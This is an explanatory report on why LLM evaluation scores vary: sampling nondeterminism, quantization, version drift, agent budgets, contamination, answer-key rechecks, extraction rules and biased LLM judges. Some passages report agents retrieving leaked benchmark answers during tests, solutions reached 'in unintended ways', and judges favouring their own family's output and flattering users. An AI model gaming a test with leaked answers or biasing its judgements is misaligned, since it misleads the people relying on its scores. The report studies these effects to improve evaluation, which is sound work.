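A model's calculations involve enormous numbers of such sums, which the hardware splits up and adds in parallel. How it splits them can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the batch, which is the group of requests the server processes together. An evaluator who uses a commercial service doesn't control which other customers' requests are in the batch. Splitting the sums differently changes the results only slightly, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores highest, and the model then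 continues from a different text.

Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which such differences in infrastructure changed results by up to nine points at temperature 0. Messing also warns that getting identical outputs doesn't mean the model is certain. At temperature 0, a model may give the same answer every time even if it assigned that answer only slightly more probability than another. Running it several times at a higher temperature would reveal that the probabilities were close.

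The precision of the stored model is a more deliberate choice. Developers usually release open-weight models with 16 bits per parameter, and many users compress them to 4 bits to fit them on a cheaper graphics card. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on tests of truthfulness, bias and refusals. The median difference was 1.7 points and the largest was 20.7, but the ranking of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons.

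Rankings were much less stable when Li and colleagues varied the prompt template, the number of examples, the temperature and the scoring method together. On XSTest, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, the 48 configurations produced all six rankings of the three models. Five of the six still occurred after excluding the step-by-step template and the highest temperature, which are less standard choices for these tests. An evaluator could therefore have ranked any of the three models first without using an unreasonable setting.

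### Which model, and which version

Researchers who write about "large language models" have usually tested only a few. The choice of model family and size can matter as much as any prompt. The expert role, for example, had opposite effects on two related models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, recommend that researchers give specific reasons for the models they select. Researchers often choose models for convenience, which gives readers no grounds for extending the result to other models.

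The choice of model also lets researchers favour a conclusion. An older or smaller model makes it easier to show that AI fails at a task, and a weak competitor makes a new system look good. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) criticises an evaluation of a literature-search system for using the long-outdated GPT-4o as its frontier competitor.

Naming the model may not be enough to identify it. Developers often offer both dated versions, which are meant to stay fixed, and a general name that points to whichever version is current. Two researchers who use the general name a month apart may be testing different models. *Version Drift* reports that in 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found substantial differences on tasks such as mathematics and writing code.

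Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability, although many people took the result above as proof that it was getting worse. Its responses to certain prompts had changed, and it needed slightly different prompts to show the same ability. A fixed prompt can therefore give a misleading picture of progress or decline between versions.

Users often suspect that developers quietly weaken a model after its release. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the pseudonymous blogger NinjaHawk (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, starting two and a half days after its launch. The model got about 97% of 2,336 screened questions either always right or always wrong, which made them useless for the test. NinjaHawk therefore asked 78 of the remaining questions every day. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten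 and 57.1% in the last ten.

Neither change was statistically significant. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the test could have missed a drop of 3 or 4 points on these questions. Because the questions were chosen for their sensitivity, such a drop would probably mean a much smaller one on ordinary questions. The result covers one model for one month, so it does not rule out silent changes in other models or at other times.

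Model withdrawal is a more certain problem. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that collected its data between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The first group of models became unavailable five days later, and by 17 August ten of the fifteen models named in the study were unavailable. The audit could repeat most of its analyses only because the researchers had saved 293 raw outputs, not just the summary scores. Trying a new prompt would have required the withdrawn models. With an open-weight model, anyone who has a copy can keep running it.

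### How long findings about models last

Even if a model stays available, a result about it may not hold for its successors. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they expressed the effect in each model as a fraction of the published effect and fitted a trend to these fractions over the models' release dates. They counted a finding as expired if the trend's value for 30 September 2026 was 0.2 or less.

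| Status in September 2026 | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, missing facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Some social biases, inventing names of software packages, susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

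Most of the published findings that were retested had disappeared or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the citations that ChatGPT produced in short literature reviews were fabricated. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, the models rarely fabricated citations.

The percentages probably do not apply to all research on LLMs. Developers have probably heard about widely cited failures and tried to fix them, so obscure findings may last longer. Some published effects may also have been too large from the start because the researchers happened to use a favourable configuration, and these would shrink in any retest. Queen and Zou's reproduction checks and their trend over release dates help to distinguish such effects from real change in the models. "Expired" describes the trend, not every model.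 Some recent models still invent citations, so anyone relying on a particular model has to test it.

Academic publishing is slow compared with these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared LLMs and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. In its 2026 sample, 69% of studies used models at least a year old. By Queen and Zou's estimate, many findings about such models would already have weakened by publication.

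Turner cites an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One* which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain biology questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The paper's discussion section acknowledges this limitation, but most readers will remember the general claim. Turner recommends that researchers post their results before peer review. This would shorten the delay before results appear, but the claim would still depend on one model.

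*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) suggests a more direct remedy: naming the tested system, dating the claim and recording any changes to the system before publication. "GPT-4o scored 68% in May 2025" stays true, whereas "large language models achieve 68%" may already be false. It also points out that claims go out of date at different rates. A ranking of models can change with the next release, while a finding about how much students trust AI may hold for years.

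A model's age matters less when the model is only an instrument. Suppose a researcher used GPT-4o to label newspaper articles and confirmed that the labels matched those of human readers. The release of a better model does not make those labels wrong. But if the newer model's labels lead to a different conclusion about the newspapers, at least one of the two sets must be misleading, because the newspapers have not changed. Rerunning the analysis with another model is therefore a useful check on this kind of study. In an evaluation, where the model itself is being studied, a different result from another model may only mean that the two models differ.

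### Scaffolds and budgets for agents

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching for a file or running a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, until the model indicates that the task is finished or reaches a limit. The scaffold is everything around the model in this loop, including the tools, the instructions and the rules for what stays in the prompt as the record of past actions grows. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold because a scaffold that shortens a long error message, for example, might cut the one line the model needed to fix its program.

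The evaluator also limits the agent's resources, usually by capping tokens, time or attempts. Extra attempts raise the chance of a success just as extra significance tests raise the chance of a false positive. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, and a reliable test shows when it has succeeded, its overall chance is 66% with three attempts and 97% with ten. Actual gains are usually smaller, because an agent that misinterprets a task once will often do so again.

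The token budget can also affect which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks with 100,000 tokens and 45% with a million, while another solves 30% and 60%. The first scores higher with the small budget and the second with the large one. Readers can see this reversal only if a paper reports success rates at more than one budget.

The reasoning budget can matter even without tools. In Ku's law-test results, turning off reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. On the larger set of questions, no prompt change shifted the accuracy of any of the six strongest models by more than 0.8 points.

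Differences in computing resources can give two laboratories different scores for the same model, tasks and scaffold, and these can look like differences in ability. If the test machine runs out of memory and stops a correct program, the harness may record a failure. With a fixed time limit, a slow connection to the model leaves the agent time for fewer steps. Extra memory and processing power can also make a task easier by letting the agent try every possibility instead of finding an efficient method.

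## Source rules for items, documents and websites

A source rule determines which test items, documents or websites a pipeline may use. Two evaluators who use the same model, prompt and budget can get different scores if their source rules differ. Papers often describe these rules in a sentence or two under a heading like "data cleaning". Most of the rules are sensible, but removing a question can change a benchmark's average as much as changing an answer does, and a researcher who has already seen the model's answers can often tell whether the removal will raise or lower it.

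### Which items count

SecBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reports 47,910 questions, but Berriche and colleagues used only 661 of them. The developers had released 3,000. Of these, 661 of the 2,730 multiple-choice questions and none of the 270 short-answer questions were in English. The language filter is easy to defend, but the resulting score covers only multiple-choice questions and 1.4% of the reported total. At 80% accuracy, the smaller sample also widens the 95% confidence interval from about ±0.4 to ±3 percentage points.

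Practical limits can also determine which items a study uses. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 100 of the 500 questions in the PHYBench benchmark because the solutions to the others were not public. They reviewed 56 of the 70 problems in another benchmark, CritPt, because they lacked experts for the rest.

Evaluators also remove "contaminated" items, which a model may have seen with their answers during training. Developers rarely publish their training data, so evaluators rely on indirect evidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for questions from MMLU. It flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search snippets and the snippets contained the correct answer word for word. This rule flagged 13.8% of the questions. Another 40.7% had some overlap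 with the snippets, so a stricter rule could have removed more than half of the test.

The paper estimates that removing the flagged items would lower accuracy in science and technology subjects by about 5.4 points. The rule flagged 18.1% of those items, so removing them could have this effect only if the model did about 30 points better on them than on the rest. A model that scores above 76% overall cannot have a gap that large, so the estimate is too high for such models. Even a real drop would not prove that the model had memorised the answers, because questions that many websites copy may be easier.

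When researchers test an LLM as a labelling instrument, they sometimes drop the texts on which human annotators disagree. Suppose two people label 1,000 newspaper articles and agree on 800. The model matches 92% of the agreed labels. On the other 200 articles, it matches a third person's decision 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 92% without the disputed articles and 85.6% with them. The lower figure is the relevant one if the researcher then uses the model to label an entire archive, because the archive will also contain many articles that people would label differently.

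### Corrections to the answer key

Correcting mistakes in an answer key improves a benchmark, but expert review is expensive, so evaluators often recheck only the questions where a model's answer was marked wrong. This can raise the model's score but never lower it, because it misses every question where the model and the key share a mistake.

In the following example, the key is wrong on 12 of 100 questions. The last three columns show how many points the model gets.

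| Answer key | Model's answer | Questions | Original key | After rechecking only "wrong" answers | After rechecking all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Same mistake as the key | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | A different mistake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **74** | **81** | **77** |

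The model's true accuracy is 77%. The original key understates it by 3 points, and the partial recheck overstates it by 4. Applying the partly corrected key to every model would still be unfair, because another model that answered the four remaining questions correctly would get no credit for them. Reviewers can correct this with little extra work by also checking a random sample of the accepted answers. If they checked half of the 74 and found two shared mistakes, they would estimate four in total and an accuracy of 77%.

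In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. They had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right each time. The recheck they describe started from Astra's apparent errors, not from answers that matched the key.

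The resulting overstatement is probably small, because most of the answers are decimals or sequences of whole numbers, and a model is unlikely to make exactly the same error as the key. But some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so shared mistakes are still possible. Chandra and colleagues also found two prompts that didn't specify a convention, and they accepted the conventions that appeared in their own runs. A new model might use a different valid convention, so anyone who reuses the key has to check the answers to those two prompts by hand.

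One-sided checking could matter much more in Ansari and colleagues' study, which covered six physics benchmarks. On four of them, physicists reviewed only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They examined 250 rejected questions and none of the 252 accepted ones. They blamed the question or its answer key in 143 cases, the grading in 95 and the model in 12. Two reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that both examined, and a third review settled those cases.

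Ansari and colleagues then dropped the 143 faulty questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic knowledge, this removed 86 of 202 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this rise could come from dropping questions the model had missed. Its original score corresponds to about 95.5 correct answers, which would give 82% if they were all on the remaining 116 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also grew, from 6.3 to 13.8 points. Selecting questions by one model's failures would tend to widen that model's lead, although a stronger model may also gain more from a cleaner test.

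CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter physics, gives better evidence that faulty questions had caused the model's ability to be underestimated. Experts reviewed every question regardless of the model's answer, found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grading procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs added missing assumptions, which may have made those questions easier, but selective checking cannot explain the increase.

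Disagreement between models and the answer key is a weaker sign of an error on some benchmarks than on others. Berriche and colleagues flagged cybersecurity questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated verifier with web search checked 998 of them and confirmed an error in 238. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, checked 122 problems on which two models gave the same answer and it differed from the key, and confirmed errors in only 6. Changing the key whenever several models agree would therefore have introduced far more errors than it fixed.

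Another approach is to correct the key before testing. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for errors in the problems and solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, and humans confirmed the few it found. This way, the agent's failures don't determine which questions are checked. But the agent was also built on Gemini, so it may well repeat an error that Gemini overlooks in the key.

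### Which documents the model can read

Many pipelines also give the model documents to read. The researcher then has to choose a corpus (a collection of documents), a search method, a way to rank the results and, for some questions, a date cutoff.

Cutoffs are essential in tests of forecasting, because researchers often ask about past events rather than wait for new ones. They restrict the search to pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested whether search engines' date filters can enforce this restriction, retrieving about 100 pages for each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With Google's filter, 71% of the questions had at least one page containing major information from after the cutoff, and 41% had a page that directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's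 filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

They found four ways for later information to get through:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer articles.** A 2016 article was free of later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
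- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether one would start by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. An open-weight model scored 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with documents free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked major information or the answer. A researcher could easily have credited this improvement to the search system.

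The experiment shows how much damage leaks can do but doesn't measure their effect in a typical test. It used 93 questions that each had at least one page revealing the answer, and it gave the model the leaking pages without the harmless ones that a forecaster would normally also see. The same model judged which pages leaked and made the forecasts, so the two steps may share some errors.

Even a perfect date filter would not remove later knowledge from the ranking of search results, so the order of old pages can still hint at what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to articles from before 2020. Pages related to the United States ranked highly, presumably because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

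*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that combines several defences: a date filter, a language model that looks for later information in the text of the results, date limits on other tools, and a block on the sites used to settle the questions. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) instead used a frozen copy of public Reddit posts and let models read only those written before a chosen date. This keeps out later edits and lets others repeat the test on the same material.

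Even when the corpus is frozen, the researcher still decides what goes into it. In Ye and colleagues' tests, retrieval helped most models only when Reddit users had discussed the event beforehand, and it made forecasts worse when the posts contained only speculation. The apparent value of retrieval therefore depends on how well the chosen corpus covers the chosen questions.

Inclusion rules have the same role when an LLM screens studies for a literature review. Suppose 20 studies are eligible. Twelve found an effect of 0.4 and eight found none, so the average is 0.24. The LLM reads only the abstracts and excludes studies whose abstracts do not mention the outcome. If authors tend to leave null results out of their abstracts, the LLM might miss four of the eight null studies, which would raise the average to 0.30. Missing four studies at random would not bias the average. Reviewers who report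 only that the LLM found 80% of the eligible studies would not show whether it missed studies at random or mainly missed null results.

### Answers found during a test

An agent with web access may find the benchmark itself online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on six medical benchmarks, mainly with the agent Tongyi DeepResearch. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the agent retrieved pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered about 98% of those questions correctly.

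Turning off web search lowered the agent's accuracy on MedMCQA from 87.3% to 72.5%. Web search also finds legitimate medical information, so this gap does not measure cheating. Comparing questions with and without leaks is not reliable either, because they may differ in difficulty. On another benchmark, MedQA, the agent did worse when its search results included sites associated with benchmarks or exams (88.0% compared with 92.8%), perhaps because it searched more on hard questions.

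Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Their detector found leaked answers for only 3 of the 149 questions they used from that exam, so answer pages alone probably added at most about 2 points.

Web access made less difference in Chandra and colleagues' physics test, where the answers were not publicly available. Astra solved 49 problems with web search and 46 without it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Each agent ran only once per condition, so Astra's three-problem gain could be due to chance.

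Blocking websites is more precise than turning off search, but the blocklist has to be complete. Wang and colleagues note that Han and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks only on Hugging Face, which hosts data sets. Medical exam questions also circulate on forums and exam preparation sites, and in one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent copied an answer from the homework site Chegg.

Evaluators also need a rule for handling leaks they find. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. For a multi-agent system, an improved detector flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic extended its blocklist and reran those questions. The model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the detector flagged 3 solutions,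 which Anthropic marked wrong without rerunning the questions, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Under the second rule, the multi-agent system would have lost all 11 answers, lowering its score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Marking leaked answers wrong penalises the model for questions it might have solved without the leak, while rerunning those questions gives it another attempt. Either choice is defensible, and the difference here is small.

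### Writing a rule that others can apply

A source rule is complete if another person can apply it to the same unfiltered material and get the same selection. The usual one-line descriptions leave too many choices unspecified for that.

| Typical description | What a third party would need |
|---|---|
| "We removed ambiguous questions." | The definition of ambiguity, who applied it, whether they had seen any model's answers, how they settled disagreements, and a list of the removed questions |
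| "We corrected the answer key." | Which answers the reviewers checked, including any that matched the key, the evidence they required for a change, and both versions of the key |
| "We used pages from before the cutoff." | The corpus or search engine, the queries, the ranking, the number of results, the exact cutoff, how the researchers dated each page, and saved copies of the text |
| "We blocked sites with answers." | The full blocklist and its date, the definition of a leak, and whether a leaked question counts as wrong, leaves the test or gets another run |
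| "An LLM selected the relevant studies." | The databases and search dates, the inclusion criteria, the model and prompt, the text it read, and a human check of a random sample of the excluded studies |

Vaccaro's preregistration template already covers the retrieval method, the corpus, and any filtering and ranking. Saved copies matter most for the live web, where even a precise rule will select different pages a month later. If researchers can't publish the material because of copyright or the need to keep test questions secret, they can still publish identifiers and let an independent auditor see it.

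Researchers should also say whether they wrote the rule before or after seeing the scores. They often have to write it afterward, because many problems, such as a faulty question or a leaked answer, only become apparent during a test. In that case, reporting the score with and without the rule lets readers see how much of the result depends on it.

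## Answer extraction, scoring and judging

After a model answers the selected questions, the evaluator has to convert its text into a score. The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues is the most detailed study of what can go wrong in this step. They ran two proprietary models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general open-weight models and four specialised security models on eight benchmarks, which contained 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. For each benchmark, they compared the published description with the released code and looked for anything that could change a score without a change in the model. They found 15 such failure modes, and every benchmark had at least two.

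Re-scoring, which applies a different rule to stored responses, was enough to measure the effect for five of the 15. Another four required re-generation, in which the model answers again under a new prompt or setting. For most of the prompt failures, the only possible comparison was between an affected model and the median of the unaffected ones. This is weaker evidence, because the difference could also reflect the affected model's weaker knowledge.

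### How a capable model can score zero

RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, uses a line break as its stop sequence. This makes sense for a model that replies with a single letter, because it cuts off any unneeded explanation after the answer. But Qwen3.6, a reasoning model, produced a line break in its reasoning before it reached an answer. The software stopped there, the extractor received an empty response, and the model scored 0.0%. When Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and deleted the reasoning before looking for the answer, the score rose to 85.9%.

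A token limit caused a similar failure on another benchmark, SecEval. Its code allows five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests returned an error message, which the code stored as the model's answer. The extractor treated stray letters from A to D in these messages as answer choices, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

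Anyone who read a few raw outputs would notice these two failures. Differences between extraction rules are easier to miss because each rule may look reasonable. RedSage-Bench comes with three rules, none labeled as official. Exact match accepts a response only if it contains only the answer. Prefix match accepts any response that begins with the answer. The third rule searches the response for a pattern that looks like a chosen option. If the correct answer is C, the response "C. HTTPS uses port 443" fails under exact match but passes under prefix match.

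The table shows the scores of five models when Berriche and colleagues applied all three rules to the same responses.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

The gap between exact and prefix match reached 79.7 points for Primus-Merged, which usually gave the answer letter and then kept writing. Six of the ten models moved by less than 2 points and four by 24 or more, so the median gap of 1.3 points doesn't represent the group. With the third rule included, the median range rises to about 13 points. An evaluator who tests an extraction rule on two or three models with small gaps could easily conclude that the rule doesn't matter.

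### What to do with unreadable answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. The extractor cannot read 10 of the answers, and 72 of the other 90 are correct. The score is 72/100 = 72% if unreadable answers count as wrong, and 72/90 = 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. A second model with 76 correct answers and no unreadable ones scores 76% either way, so the choice of denominator determines which model scores higher.

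Dividing by all the questions suits a user who needs a usable answer every time. Dividing by the readable answers comes closer to measuring knowledge, but only if whether an answer is readable has nothing to do with how hard the question is. If the model mostly breaks the format on hard questions, the 80% score is too high. Reporting the number of unreadable answers lets readers calculate both scores. They can also work out that the model would have scored between 72% and 82% if all its answers had been readable.

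The two rules can give very different scores, as they do on a CTI-Bench task that asks models to match descriptions of vulnerabilities to a standard list of software weaknesses. The extractor could read only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark's own rule divides by the number of readable answers, which gives 100%, while dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%. Neither is a good measure of Gemma-4's ability, since it scored 70.9% with a different prompt format and more flexible answer extraction.

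The choice of denominator can change a score even when every output is readable. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and its formula divides the total prediction error by the text's length. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the same total error, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on one data set is 5.47 when length is counted in tokens and 8.79 when it is counted in words.

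When an LLM labels data for a study, leaving out unreadable answers changes the sample. Suppose 300 of 1,000 newspaper articles are hostile to a policy, and the model refuses to label 100 of the hostile ones because they contain slurs. Even if all its other labels are right, the hostile share falls from 30% to 200/900, or 22%.

### Bugs and defensible choices

The audit's largest effects come from both mistakes and choices on which reasonable evaluators differ. The table separates the two and shows the largest effect next to the median.

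| What changed | Largest effect (points) | Median (points) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sequence that cut off the reasoning | 85.9 | One model affected | Bug |
| Token limit below the service's minimum | 81.1 | One model affected | Bug |
| Confusing placeholder in the prompt | 90.9 | 81.3 (four affected models) | Bug |
| Exact or prefix match | 79.7 | 1.3 (ten models) | Choice |
| Written answer or most probable option | 40.9 | 2.8 (eight models) | Choice |
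| Credit for naming a related hacking group | 30.0 | 14.0 (ten models) | Choice |
| Unreadable severity ratings left out or given the maximum error | 85.4 | 55.9 (nine affected models) | Choice |

CyberMetric's prompt specifies the answer format "ANSWER: X", and Gemma-4 often copied the placeholder X instead of replacing it with a letter. No evaluator would defend this outcome, and the fix for a bug like this is clear once someone finds it.

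Researchers can disagree about whether naming a related group deserves credit, because they may want to measure different things. CTI-Bench tests whether a model can identify the group behind an attack, and in one case Llama-3.3 named Transparent Tribe instead of SideCopy. A strict rule marks this wrong, while the benchmark's lenient rule gives credit because the groups are related. An analyst who needs a lead might prefer the lenient rule, but a prosecutor probably would not. Berriche and colleagues also report a gap of up to 70 points between attribution scores, but this compares the lenient rule on CTI-Bench with a strict rule on AthenaBench, which has different questions. The 30-point gap in the table comes from the same answers to the same 50 questions.

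Whether exact match is defensible depends on the purpose of the test. If another program will read the model's output and can accept only a single letter, a wordy answer is a failure. But none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test whether a model follows a format, so exact match is a poor choice for them.

### What a common harness changes

Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks through one harness, which standardised the prompts, inference settings, extraction and scoring as far as the tasks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight. On 100 computer security questions from MMLU, all four specialised security models fell at least three places. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, each of these large moves kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so chance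 in the selection of questions does not explain them.

GPT-5.4 was the exception only because of how the rank changes were counted. The published changes imply that its "original" SecEval score was obtained after the token limit had been fixed. If that score had been obtained with the limit in the released code, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first.

The common harness removes bugs and makes the benchmarks more consistent with each other, but its ranking is not definitive. It counts unreadable answers as wrong, gives no partial credit for attribution, and scores written answers instead of the probabilities of the options. Berriche and colleagues list reasonable alternatives to each of these rules. They also had to build parts of some "original" pipelines themselves. SecBench, for example, came without a prompt, an extractor or inference settings, so its rank changes reflect differences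 between two pipelines they built.

Their harness also uses GPT-5.4, one of the ten models, to extract and grade the answers. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the stored responses of the nine models other than itself, including GPT-5.4. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of about 437,500 verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself than when Claude graded it. Human annotators found GPT-5.4's verdict correct in 113 of 120 cases chosen to be difficult.

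### LLM judges and their preferences

Judges agree this closely when they only have to compare a short answer with a key. The choice of judge matters much more when an evaluation asks which of two open-ended responses is better, as many do. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave judges pairs of responses from data sets that label one response as better. On 439 varied questions, five LLM judges from 2026 picked the response labelled as better between 72% and 80% of the time. Some labels may be wrong, so these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, but they show that the judges often disagree.

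Lukassen and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant features, such as the order of the responses, changed the verdicts. To separate bias from random variation, they measured the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the order and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. After this subtraction, swapping the order changed 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges, and at most 6 for the 2026 judges.

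The 2026 judges still reacted to an emotional tone or an added citation at least as strongly as the older ones did. All five penalised padding in a good response, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. A developer who made a model wordier to raise its score from an older judge could therefore lower its score from a newer one. Some of these reactions may be justified, since the citations were invented and an emotional rewrite can make a response less clear.

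The improvement in order bias does not extend to every kind of judge. Lukassen and colleagues found order bias in all eight typed decision models they tested. These models return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and evaluators have a reason to switch to them because they cost far less than LLM judges. *MM-JudgeBias* also found order effects in judges that accept images, although the size of the effects varied widely.

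 In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), these judges were even more sensitive to the length of a response than to its position.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, also found severe order effects in older open-weight judges. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared each other's responses in both orders, and in 55.4% of the pairs the judge picked a different winner after the swap. Judges choosing at random would do this only half the time, so many of these verdicts must have depended on position. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This cancels the bias, but it also discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs.

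Evaluators also choose the rubric, which tells the judge what to reward. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to weigh six criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore the answers' order and length. Order still affected the typed decision models' verdicts, so the instruction alone did not remove the bias. Asking these models about each criterion separately and averaging the results changed between 1% and 9% of their verdicts, depending on the model. Changes of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched systems.

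### Judges that favour their own kind

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own responses. It is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by using verdicts from other LLMs as a standard of quality. The method is only as reliable as those verdicts, and the other LLMs may share some of the judge's biases.

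Awuni and colleagues studied a related bias, in which a judge favours other models from its own family, and found a way to separate it from quality. They measured a judge's support for a family as the share of comparisons that the family won, counting ties as half. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62% support and the other families an average of 46%, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi responses 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it showed no apparent bias.

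But Qwen's responses were the strongest in the study and Yi's were the weakest. A fairer comparison keeps the responses the same and changes the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen responses 54.4% support and Yi responses 42.1%, so both families gained 7.6 points when the judge came from their own family. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the responses did not reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

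Familiarity may explain part of this preference. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, per token, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that familiarity causes the bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling judges whose response they are reading can also bias their verdicts, in either direction. Evaluators can easily avoid this by hiding the models' names, but a judge can still recognize a familiar style. A panel of judges from several model families helps with that bias, but researchers also have to choose its members. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

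### Shared harnesses and reporting formats

Many evaluators use a public harness instead of writing their own code. This prevents many small mistakes and makes tests easier to repeat, but different harnesses can run different tests under the same benchmark name. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular harnesses, lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect, with nominally the same settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias.

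The harnesses were measuring different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, while Inspect compared the probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C and so on). A model may assign the highest probability to the right answer text but not to the corresponding letter. Batzner and colleagues cite an older case in which LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another.

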